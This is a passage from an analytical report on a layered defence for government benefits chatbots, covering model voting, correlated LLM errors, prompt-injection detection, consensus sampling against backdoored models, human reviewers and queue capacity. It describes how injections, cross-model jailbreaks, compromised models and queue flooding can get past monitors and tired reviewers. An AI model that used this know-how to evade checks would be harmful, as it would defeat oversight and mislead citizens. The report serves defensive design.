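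If a department follows Patil's advice and stores only attack patterns, a claimant who wants to challenge a wrongful flag won't have the conversation that caused it. The department should therefore keep flagged conversations at least until the deadline for complaints has passed.

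## Asking several models to agree

A chatbot that relies on one model for a check has no second answer to reveal that model's mistakes. Layer 6 of CivicShield therefore asks several models the same question and treats disagreement as a warning. Patil proposed this layer but did not test it, so the evidence has to come from older engineering experiments and other people's tests of language models.

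### From spare hardware to spare models

Patil borrows the idea from triple modular redundancy, which is used in aircraft and nuclear plants. Three units make the same calculation, and a voting component passes on the result that at least two of them give, so a fault in one unit doesn't change the output.

Redundancy works for parts that wear out, because wear in one unit is usually unrelated to wear in the others. Software fails because of design faults instead, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that separate programs don't automatically fail independently. Even hardware can share a weakness. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant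 system.

They also describe systems that compare two programs without voting. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnects if the outputs of its two programs differ by too much, and a Swedish railway system turns the signals red when its programs disagree. Both designs need a safe response to disagreement. A chatbot has one, because it can decline to answer and offer a link or a transfer to a person.

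CivicShield uses several opinions in three ways:

- **Comparing answers.** Two models from different makers each answer the question. If the meanings diverge significantly, the system flags the case for review.
- **Voting on safety.** A trained classifier, a general language model acting as judge and a rule-based checker each give a verdict. The majority decides, but a single "unsafe" verdict also sends the case to a person.
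- **Checking policy.** A separate checker tests the answer against government regulations, authoritative facts and standards for official tone.

Patil expects only 5% to 10% of questions to reach this layer. These are questions that have a high risk score or concern high-stakes matters such as legal guidance or benefit eligibility. That estimate looks low for a benefits chatbot, because many of its users will ask about eligibility.

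### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three checkers is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. A two-of-three vote is wrong when exactly two checkers are wrong or all three are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three checkers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. If they always fail on the same inputs, the vote errs 10% of the time, and the two extra checkers add cost without reducing errors.

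The system could instead block a message whenever any of the three checkers flags it. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three, but the system would also block $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$ of legitimate questions.

| Overlap between errors | Majority: attacks missed | Majority: legitimate questions stopped | Any objection: attacks missed | Any objection: legitimate questions stopped |
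|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Complete | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, close to the 0.4 assumed in that row. The row's figures come from a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) in which some inputs are harder than others for every checker. At this correlation, a majority vote is hardly better than one checker. Blocking an input when any checker objects still catches many more attacks than a single checker would, but it also blocks nearly twice as many legitimate questions.

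CivicShield combines the two rules. If the checkers' errors were independent, two or more checkers would flag 972 of every 1,000 attacks, exactly one would flag 27, and one attack would pass. Of every 1,000 legitimate questions that reached the vote, two or more checkers would flag 28 and exactly one would flag 243. A person would have to review all 271.

Patil estimates that layer 6 wrongly escalates 0.5% of the legitimate questions it checks. That figure fits a majority vote better than it fits his design. If each checker wrongly flagged 3.5% of legitimate questions, which is his midpoint estimate for semantic screening, a majority would flag about 0.4% of them, but 10% would be flagged by at least one checker.

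### Separate programs that failed together

In the 1980s, many engineers assumed that programs written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

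Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independent errors would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far all occurred at both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The specification didn't cause this mistake. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, and people tend to make mistakes in the hard parts.

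Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and didn't claim that multiple versions never help. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share even more mistakes than the students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public sets of results from multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set and 42% in the other. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection,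 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Kohli measured how much such overlap weakens a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. He counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the number of independent votes the panel is worth is

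$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this figure above 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel should do better on plainer questions. But the limit on adding judges is general. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for one model of correlated errors, that a majority vote has a minimum error rate no matter how many voters are added.

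The average correlation between pairs can also understate how often every model on a panel is wrong, in which case a vote can't recover the correct answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 makers. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), although a calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

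Stronger models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even for models from different makers and with different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the models' accuracy. Both teams tested models from early 2025 or earlier. Chen's pool included much newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and they too were wrong on those 17 problems.

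That doesn't make a weaker model a better partner, because stronger models also make fewer errors to share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

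Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.3, would both accept 3.7% of false claims. Two stronger models, each wrong 3% of the time, would both accept 1.8% even if the correlation were 0.6.

Choosing models from different families helps less than Patil's emphasis on diversity suggests. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to extract a verdict on each claim from the model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

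A vote can also do worse than its best member, because weaker models outvote it. On one of Kohli's test sets, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best judge 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closest to testing a government chatbot's work, with 15 models answering legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't reveal which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

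Some of these shared errors may be faults in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons GPT-4.1 and several Claude models confidently gave the same wrong answers. Although its sample was small, the paper shows that agreement between models from different makers is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Ensembles against prompt injection

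Most of those tests measure knowledge, and models that make the same errors about law or maths might not miss the same attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested attack detection for Singapore's public-service chatbots. The live guardrail uses one small Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, to judge each conversation. The test set had 770 legitimate prompts from real chatbots and 159 attacks generated by software. Flash-Lite flagged 87% of the attacks and about 4% of the legitimate prompts, taking 1.5 seconds per prompt.

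The team then combined up to four of five candidate judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. They chose the weights using four-fifths of the data and tested the combination on the rest, repeating this five times.

| Judges combined | Combinations tested | Combinations that beat their best smaller subset | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | Not applicable | 0.880 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
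| Three | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| Four | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

The best combination of three judges would make roughly seven fewer mistakes in 929 prompts than the best single judge. This probably overstates the gain, because luck partly determines which of ten combinations scores best. The best pair, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, came from the same provider, so a rule requiring different providers would have excluded it. Le and colleagues suggest using this pair to label data offline, where speed matters less.

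Giving one model several roles can make detection worse. *CourtGuard* (2025) compared a direct detector with a court-like arrangement of agents running on the same model. Averaged over three small models, the court was 19.5 percentage points less accurate on emails containing injections and 6.4 points more accurate on harmless messages that resemble injections. Accuracy on the injection emails fell from 60% to 15% with one model but rose from 17% to 26% with another.

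Two other tests are more favourable. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) placed a group of model judges after a safety classifier and reported fewer false alarms while still detecting most attacks, with an average F1 of 0.91. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), committees of models protected automated judges against injection, but in preliminary experiments, committees from a single model family helped much less. This supports Patil's case for diversity, at least for that kind of attack.

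But some attacks work on nearly every model. Patil cites a jailbreak, found by the security company HiddenLayer, that worked on models from seven families with a single prompt. If an attack like that produced similar harmful answers from both of CivicShield's answering models, comparing the answers would not detect it, and the safety vote would have to catch it.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare how likely each model is to write a given answer. Their method assumes that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which ones. It works in four steps:

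1. Software picks a model at random, and the model writes an answer.
2. The software calculates the probability that each of the $k$ models would have written exactly that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After $R$ failed attempts it gives no answer.

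Suppose two of three models are safe and the third is compromised. The compromised model writes an answer containing a fake payment address. It had a 30% chance of writing that answer, and each safe model had a 0.01% chance. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.01%, which is about a thousandth of the average of all three (about 10%), so the software accepts the answer about once in a thousand times. If the three probabilities were 2%, 3% and 4%, it would accept the answer 83% of the time.

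The method guarantees that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. If those models gave an unsafe answer once in a million times and $R$ were 10, the limit would be one in 100,000, even if the other models were hostile. The guarantee holds without anyone having to define "unsafe" in advance.

The method often gives no answer. If $Z$ measures how much the models' probabilities overlap, from 0 to 1, the chance of no answer after $R$ attempts is $(1-Z)^R$. With an overlap of 0.1 and ten attempts, that is 35%. Models can word a tax answer in many ways, so the overlap for a full paragraph could be far smaller. The service also needs the models' output probabilities, which providers of closed models may not share.

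Kalai and colleagues say their method is better suited to defending against backdoors than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in several models to defeat the method. A jailbreak that works on many models leaves too few safe ones for the method to work. Indirect injection causes a similar problem for a chatbot that retrieves documents, because every model receives the same planted text.

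*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) notes that hostile models can also make the software more likely to reject safe answers by giving those answers very low probabilities. The paper proposes a variant that always answers, choosing among the rejected answers if every attempt fails, but this variant needs a majority of the models to be safe. A public service has little reason to want it, since the service can send the user to official guidance or a member of staff when the models don't overlap.

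### Better second opinions than another model

A second model might have repeated GOV.UK Chat's mistake about capital gains tax on a house given to a sister, perhaps by applying the rule for gifts between spouses. The two models would then have agreed on the wrong answer. Both would probably have used the same retrieved passages, so if the search had missed the right rule, neither model would have had it.

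Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answer. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "tax is due on this gift" and "no tax is due on this gift". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their ordinary output. It misses the rest because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

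Correct answers can also be worded differently. One model may write that a pensioner keeps the winter fuel payment if their taxable income is £35,000 or less, and another that only people with more than £35,000 must repay it. Those answers agree, but a program that compares embeddings might rate them as less alike than "you must repay it" and "you need not repay it". It would be safer to have each model fill in fixed fields, such as the answer (yes, no or depends), the income limit and the source page, and have software compare those.

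Models that judge answers are also biased. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. GOV.UK Chat has used the same model to write and check answers, so it would be worth testing a different model for the check.

For many parts of an answer, though, a fixed rule or the source text is a better check than any model.

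| Part of the answer | Better second opinion |
|---|---|
| Links and phone numbers | A list of official addresses and numbers |
| Payment rates, income limits and deadlines | The current figures in an official table |
| Eligibility under fixed conditions | The conditions written as code |
| Explanations of guidance | The relevant passage, found by a separate search |
| Tone, intent and unusual requests | A different model or a person |

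A fixed rule isn't trained on the same text as the models, so it is less likely to share their mistakes. If a planted comment led the chatbot to include a fake payment site, a rule that allows only official links would block the answer even if five models had approved it. Rules can be incomplete or out of date, but staff can read and correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly recommends better individual models or answers based on source texts over consensus among models.

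CivicShield's safety vote uses two language models and one checker that applies fixed rules. Under a simple majority, the models would outvote the rule-based checker if both missed the same attack. Sending every objection to a person avoids this but causes many false alarms. A department could instead let the rule-based checker block an answer on its own, and count the models' objections only when both object. That would reduce the false alarms but let through more attacks that only one model detects.

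Where no rule or source text settles the question, a person can probably give a more independent second opinion than another model can. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

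## Handing conversations to people

Human staff are the last layer of defence. They take minutes where software takes seconds, cost far more per case, and often accept wrong answers that a computer has drafted. Patil still relies on them for CivicShield's hardest cases.

### The five tiers in CivicShield

Patil modelled layer 7 on how pilots take over from an autopilot. It has five tiers, and which one applies depends on the conversation's risk score and trust level, the type of question and any anomaly signals.

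| Tier | Trigger | What staff see | Wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | A routine question, such as one about opening hours | Nothing | None |
| Monitored autonomous | A moderately complex question, or a flag from layer 3 alone | Logs, some time after the answer | None |
| Human on the loop | A higher-stakes question | The conversation, almost live | None, unless someone steps in |
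| Human in the loop | A critical question, such as one about legal rights | The draft answer, before the citizen sees it | Until someone approves it |
| Human takeover | A detected attack, or too much uncertainty | The full conversation | Until a member of staff is free |

He estimates a delay of 2 to 15 minutes per escalation but doesn't break it down by tier, so the last column is based on how each tier works.

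Reviewing logs can reveal a new kind of attack or a faulty page, but only after someone has read the bad answer. Live monitoring isn't much better, because at GOV.UK Chat's speed a supervisor would have about 11 seconds to notice a bad draft and stop it, while also watching other conversations. Only approval and takeover reliably involve a person before an answer reaches the citizen.

The takeover tier also sends both suspected attackers and confused citizens to employees. An attacker who failed to manipulate the chatbot would then be talking to someone who may be able to open records that the chatbot can't.

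### Helping, judging and approving

A handover can mean helping a citizen whom the chatbot couldn't help, judging a suspected attack, or approving an action such as a change of bank details. These jobs need different staff and different information.

| Job | Suitable staff | What they need to see | What they should not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a citizen | An adviser who knows the benefit or tax | The question, the chatbot's answer and its sources, and the citizen's record after sign-in | The risk score |
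| Judging a suspected attack | A security analyst | The transcript, the layers that flagged it and similar recent cases | The citizen's record, in most cases |
| Approving an action | A caseworker with authority to refuse | The proposed change, the details on file and the result of the identity check | The chatbot's case for approving it |

An adviser who sees a high risk score may treat an anxious fraud victim as a suspect. An analyst who doesn't know the benefits system may mistake an odd but honest question for an attack.

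*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends giving oversight to people who have the expertise to evaluate the output and don't gain from approving it. In a benefits office, that would rule out a team with a target for cases closed per hour. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions.

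### How many staff it takes

Patil expects 1% to 3% of questions to reach a person. For a service with one million questions a month, 2% escalated and 8.5 minutes each (the midpoint of his range), the work comes to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 8.5 \text{ minutes} = 170{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

If a full-time employee spends 120 hours a month on cases, the service needs about 24 of them.

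| What goes to staff | Cases a month | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of questions | 10,000 | 1,400 | 12 |
| 2% of questions | 20,000 | 2,800 | 24 |
| 5%, the limit Patil sets for legitimate questions | 50,000 | 7,100 | 59 |
| 12%, the share of in-scope questions GOV.UK Chat leaves unanswered | 120,000 | 17,000 | 142 |
| 13.8%, the share of benign scenarios flagged in the simulation | 138,000 | 19,600 | 163 |

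The time per case matters as much as the number of cases. If 2% of conversations are escalated, handling them would take about 670 hours at two minutes each and 5,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Patil's range also describes the citizen's delay, which this calculation treats as staff time.

Reviewing every flag would therefore take about seven times as many staff as the 2% plan. Reading a log is quicker than handling a live case, but even at one minute per flag, the reviews would add 2,300 hours. A random 5% sample would take about 115 hours and be large enough to estimate how often the flags are right, but reviewers would not read most of the attacks.

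The 2% estimate looks low even without those reviews. If 7.5% of traffic reached layer 6 and its three checkers were each independently wrong 10% of the time, their objections alone would send staff about 20,000 legitimate questions a month, which would use up the whole 2%.

Handing 2% of questions to staff for 8.5 minutes each takes about ten seconds of staff time per question, averaged over all questions. At $30 an hour, that costs 8.5 cents, more than the 1.1 to 5.5 cents Patil estimates for all the extra computing, though he expects staff to add only modestly to the average cost of a question.

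### How many attacks and errors reviewers miss

Patil assumes that reviewers miss 5% of the attacks that reach them and raise almost no false alarms. He measured neither rate, and the available experiments suggest that both are too optimistic. He also uses the 5% figure to estimate how many attacks get through the whole stack.

The closest test of having people approve AI drafts before they are sent comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Nine in ten considered the drafts trustworthy. A benefits adviser approving a fluent answer would have much the same job, though the exact miss rate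 depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose for the four faulty drafts.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it, may explain part of this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

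Other experiments have found a weaker effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result, while all four of the others tested experts on tasks from their own field. Trained caseworkers may therefore be less prone to this bias, but Biro's doctors were also experts doing a familiar task.

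AI assistance can also make reviewers faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The assistant provided citations, so reviewers had more to check than its conclusion.

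Suspected attacks are also hard to judge because most flagged questions are innocent. If 1.9% of questions were attacks, as in the GOV.UK Chat pilots, and CivicShield flagged questions at the rates in its simulation, only about 9% of the flags would be correct. People tend to miss rare targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report that students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51.1% of them when these cells made up 10% of the images. A majority vote among several students made this worse, because the typical student was wrong about these cells more often than right.

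The same team ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. When 20% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of those images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the rest. Sorting cell images is very different from reading transcripts, so the rates won't be exactly the same. But Epping and colleagues note that the effect also occurs in radiology and airport baggage screening, so it probably occurs when people review chat logs too.

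If reviewers mistook 10% of honest conversations for attacks, this would affect up to 2,000 of the 20,000 people escalated each month. Some of these cases have no clear right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models, playing different reviewer roles, label 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though this is weak evidence about human reviewers.

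*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most research on oversight uses artificial tasks or is conceptual, so no published figure can directly replace Patil's 5%, and a range would be better. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. Until a department has measured its own reviewers, it should probably plan for them to miss at least 20% of attacks, and perhaps more than half.

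The food-benefits simulation also shows why a failed review can be worse than no flag. In its combined design, unflagged cases still received an ordinary review, but flagged cases did not, so nobody caught errors that the first reviewer failed to correct. A chatbot should therefore keep its other checks running after a reviewer clears a conversation.

### Measuring and helping reviewers

A department can measure how often its reviewers miss problems by planting known attacks and faulty answers among the real cases, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Reviewers would have to catch 59 planted attacks in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 5% of such attacks.

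Planted cases can also train reviewers to expect attacks. Epping and colleagues mixed cell images with known answers into the work and told people whether they had judged those images correctly. When half of these feedback images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the work but raised more false alarms. In a public service, those false alarms would affect honest citizens, so a second person should confirm any decision to cut somebody off.

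With matching feedback, the team got its best result by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no, pooling nine people's answers and correcting for their tendency to guess too low. This reduced misses to about 9% and false alarms to about 3%. Having nine people review every escalated case would take 25,500 hours a month, so a department could use this method only for a few serious cases.

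Approvers need a different kind of help, because they have to notice what an answer leaves out. This is hard for software too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI checker flagged only 16.4% of clinical notes that lacked an important fact, and wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes. A system that listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A similar checklist of conditions from the guidance might help a human approver notice, for example, that an answer about the winter fuel payment omits the income limit.

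Staff also spend time reviewing drafts that aren't useful. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. The system drafted replies to every patient message, including the 80% that got no response, so staff had more to read.

### Soft blocks and handover in practice

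A soft block is a refusal that offers another route, such as a link to guidance, help with rewording the question, a callback or a transfer to staff. Patil wants every refusal to work this way, so that a false alarm delays a citizen without shutting them out. He aims to resolve these cases in under five minutes on average, which is hard to reconcile with his figure of 2 to 15 minutes per escalation.

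Keeping the promise of a transfer to staff also depends on how many people accept the offer. CivicShield's simulated layers blocked 21 of the 150 ordinary government conversations. If each block offered a transfer and everyone accepted, 14% of ordinary conversations would go to staff. Offering a link or a clarifying question first would shorten the queue, but people who still need a member of staff should be able to reach one.

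GOV.UK Chat could not hand conversations to staff during its pilots. Some users wanted an adviser with access to their personal information. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service said it was working towards transfers to departmental support within the same interface, which it described as a longer-term plan. The "human review" entry in DSIT's official record refers to the citizen, who can check the linked pages.

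Frida, the chatbot of Norway's welfare agency NAV, can pass users to staff during office hours. Outside those hours, a service like this needs a different soft block, such as offering a callback. GOV.UK Chat would have to collect the phone number on a separate form, because its personal-data filter rejects questions that contain one.

Most of the demand for handover would probably come from people the chatbot couldn't help, not from suspected attacks. If only one in six users whose in-scope question went unanswered asked for a person, they would use up the 2% allowance.

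### Flooding the queue

The queue for human help is an easy target for an attacker who wants to disrupt a service, because its capacity is small. Suppose the 20,000 monthly cases arrive at random over 160 working hours, or 125 an hour, with 20 staff on duty. The standard Erlang C queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes. If an attacker adds 12 cases an hour, the average wait rises to about 12 minutes once the queue settles. With 17 extra cases an hour, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

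A flood of cases can also tire reviewers until they approve something harmful. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. The best escalation rate in the simulation was 64%, which let 42% through. These results depend on assumed fatigue, not observations of people, but they show how extra escalation could make a service less safe.

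In the same simulation, an attacker hid one harmful action among harmless ones. With a policy that escalated 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a policy that escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

Putting suspected attacks in a separate queue would stop them from delaying citizens who need help. A service with sign-in can also limit how many live transfers one account may request in a day, while leaving the phone line open. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer and a record of how long cases have waited. When the approval queue is full, the safe default is to leave the action undone and tell the citizen, because automatic approval would let attackers get actions approved by flooding the queue.

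### Which oversight duties apply

Most legal duties of human oversight concern decisions about people, so they mostly don't reach a chatbot that restates public guidance.

| Rule | Chatbot that restates guidance | Assistant that decides claims or changes records |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight under the EU's AI Act | Probably not | Yes, if it assesses eligibility for essential benefits |
| Human intervention under EU and British data law | Not for the answer itself | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
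| US rules for high-impact AI | Probably not | Yes, if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
| Accessibility law | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, and public bodies must give them training and authority. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

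In Britain, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision. A caseworker who approved every payment change within seconds might not meet that test, and the citizen would then still have the right to human intervention.

Patil maps CivicShield to a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office but notes that another, M-25-21, replaced it in 2025. The newer memorandum still requires human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact uses.

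Accessibility law also covers the handover. Patil wants every escalation screen to meet version 2.2 of the international web accessibility guidelines, although the American standard for federal agencies still refers to version 2.0. In Britain, the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people could require a public body to let someone who can't use the chatbot reach a person, even when data law doesn't.

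According to DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists decisions, so the service probably has no general duty to involve a person in its answers. That would change if a later version assessed a claim or altered a record.

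## Combining the layers: order, decision rules, false alarms and cost

Staff can handle only a small share of questions, so software has to handle the rest quickly and cheaply. How well it does this depends on the order in which the layers run and the rule that combines their results into one decision.

### One question's path through CivicShield

Suppose a claimant asks about payment dates, then writes that her former partner knows her password and asks how he could get into her benefits account. The table traces this invented question through the layers, with Patil's estimate of each layer's cost.

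| Layer | What happens | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access limits | Software confirms that her session may search public guidance | Almost none |
| 2. Perimeter filtering | No known attack phrase matches | Almost none |
| 3. Semantic screening | The question is close to the attack sentences, so the layer flags it | 20% of a model call |
| 4. State tracking | The risk score rises to about 0.05 | 5% |
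| 5. Anomaly detection | Nothing in the conversation is unusual | 30% |
| 6. Consensus | Because of the flag, a second model also answers and three checkers vote | 3 to 5 model calls |
| 7. Staff | The log joins a queue for later review | Staff time |

She gets an answer, probably a few seconds later than usual. A routine question with no flag would have skipped layer 6.

Patil is inconsistent about what starts layer 6. His flag rule starts it for every flagged question, as in this example, but his diagram of the request flow starts it only when the risk score passes a threshold. The diagram also appears to let the system block a message before layer 4 updates the conversation's state. An attacker could then keep trying new wording without raising the risk score, so blocked messages should still count towards the score.

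### Cascades

A cascade checks everything with a method that uses little compute, and runs a more compute-intensive check only on what the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first check is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the internal activity the model already produces while answering.

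The cascade ran for a month as a shadow deployment on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The company's first published version had refused 0.38%. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier checking every exchange. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any version tested.

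A benefits chatbot is unlikely to have a false-alarm rate as low as 0.05%. Few ordinary questions resemble a request for a weapon, but citizens regularly ask about fraud, stolen identities and controlled drugs.

Cascades reduce false alarms because both checks have to flag a message. If the first check, which uses less compute, flags 5% of legitimate questions and the second flags 2% of those, the cascade stops only 0.1%. But the cascade also misses any attack that either check misses. If each check catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the cascade catches about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage of an earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though that sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

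CivicShield's layer 3 isn't sensitive enough to be the trigger for layer 6. It flagged 47% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, and layer 6 can't catch the other 53% unless something else activates it.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and only those in between go to a more expensive language model. A department that rents a closed model usually can't build a probe, but it could use two thresholds with a small off-topic classifier instead.

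### The pass, flag and block rule

In Patil's simulation, each message or conversation has one of three outcomes:

- It passes if no layer detects anything.
- It gets a flag if only layer 3 detects something. The chatbot answers, but the system logs the answer, starts layer 6 and marks the conversation for later review.
- The system blocks it if there is corroboration, meaning that layer 2 also flags it, the risk score is above 0.5, or layer 3 has flagged at least two messages in the conversation.

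Requiring corroboration is sensible, because one doubtful verdict shouldn't stop a citizen from getting an answer. But two flags from the same layer are weak corroboration. If the claimant gets an unhelpful answer and rewords her question, she will probably mention passwords and accounts again. Layer 3 may then flag her a second time, and the rule would block her for asking the same question twice.

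Separate layers can also react to the same vocabulary. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a simple list of keywords and patterns. It caught only 3.5% of injections in their main test but flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble attacks. CivicShield's layer 2 raised no false alarms in the simulation, but a longer list might flag the same fraud victims as layer 3. Evidence that doesn't depend on wording, such as a blocked attempt to open somebody else's record, would be much better corroboration.

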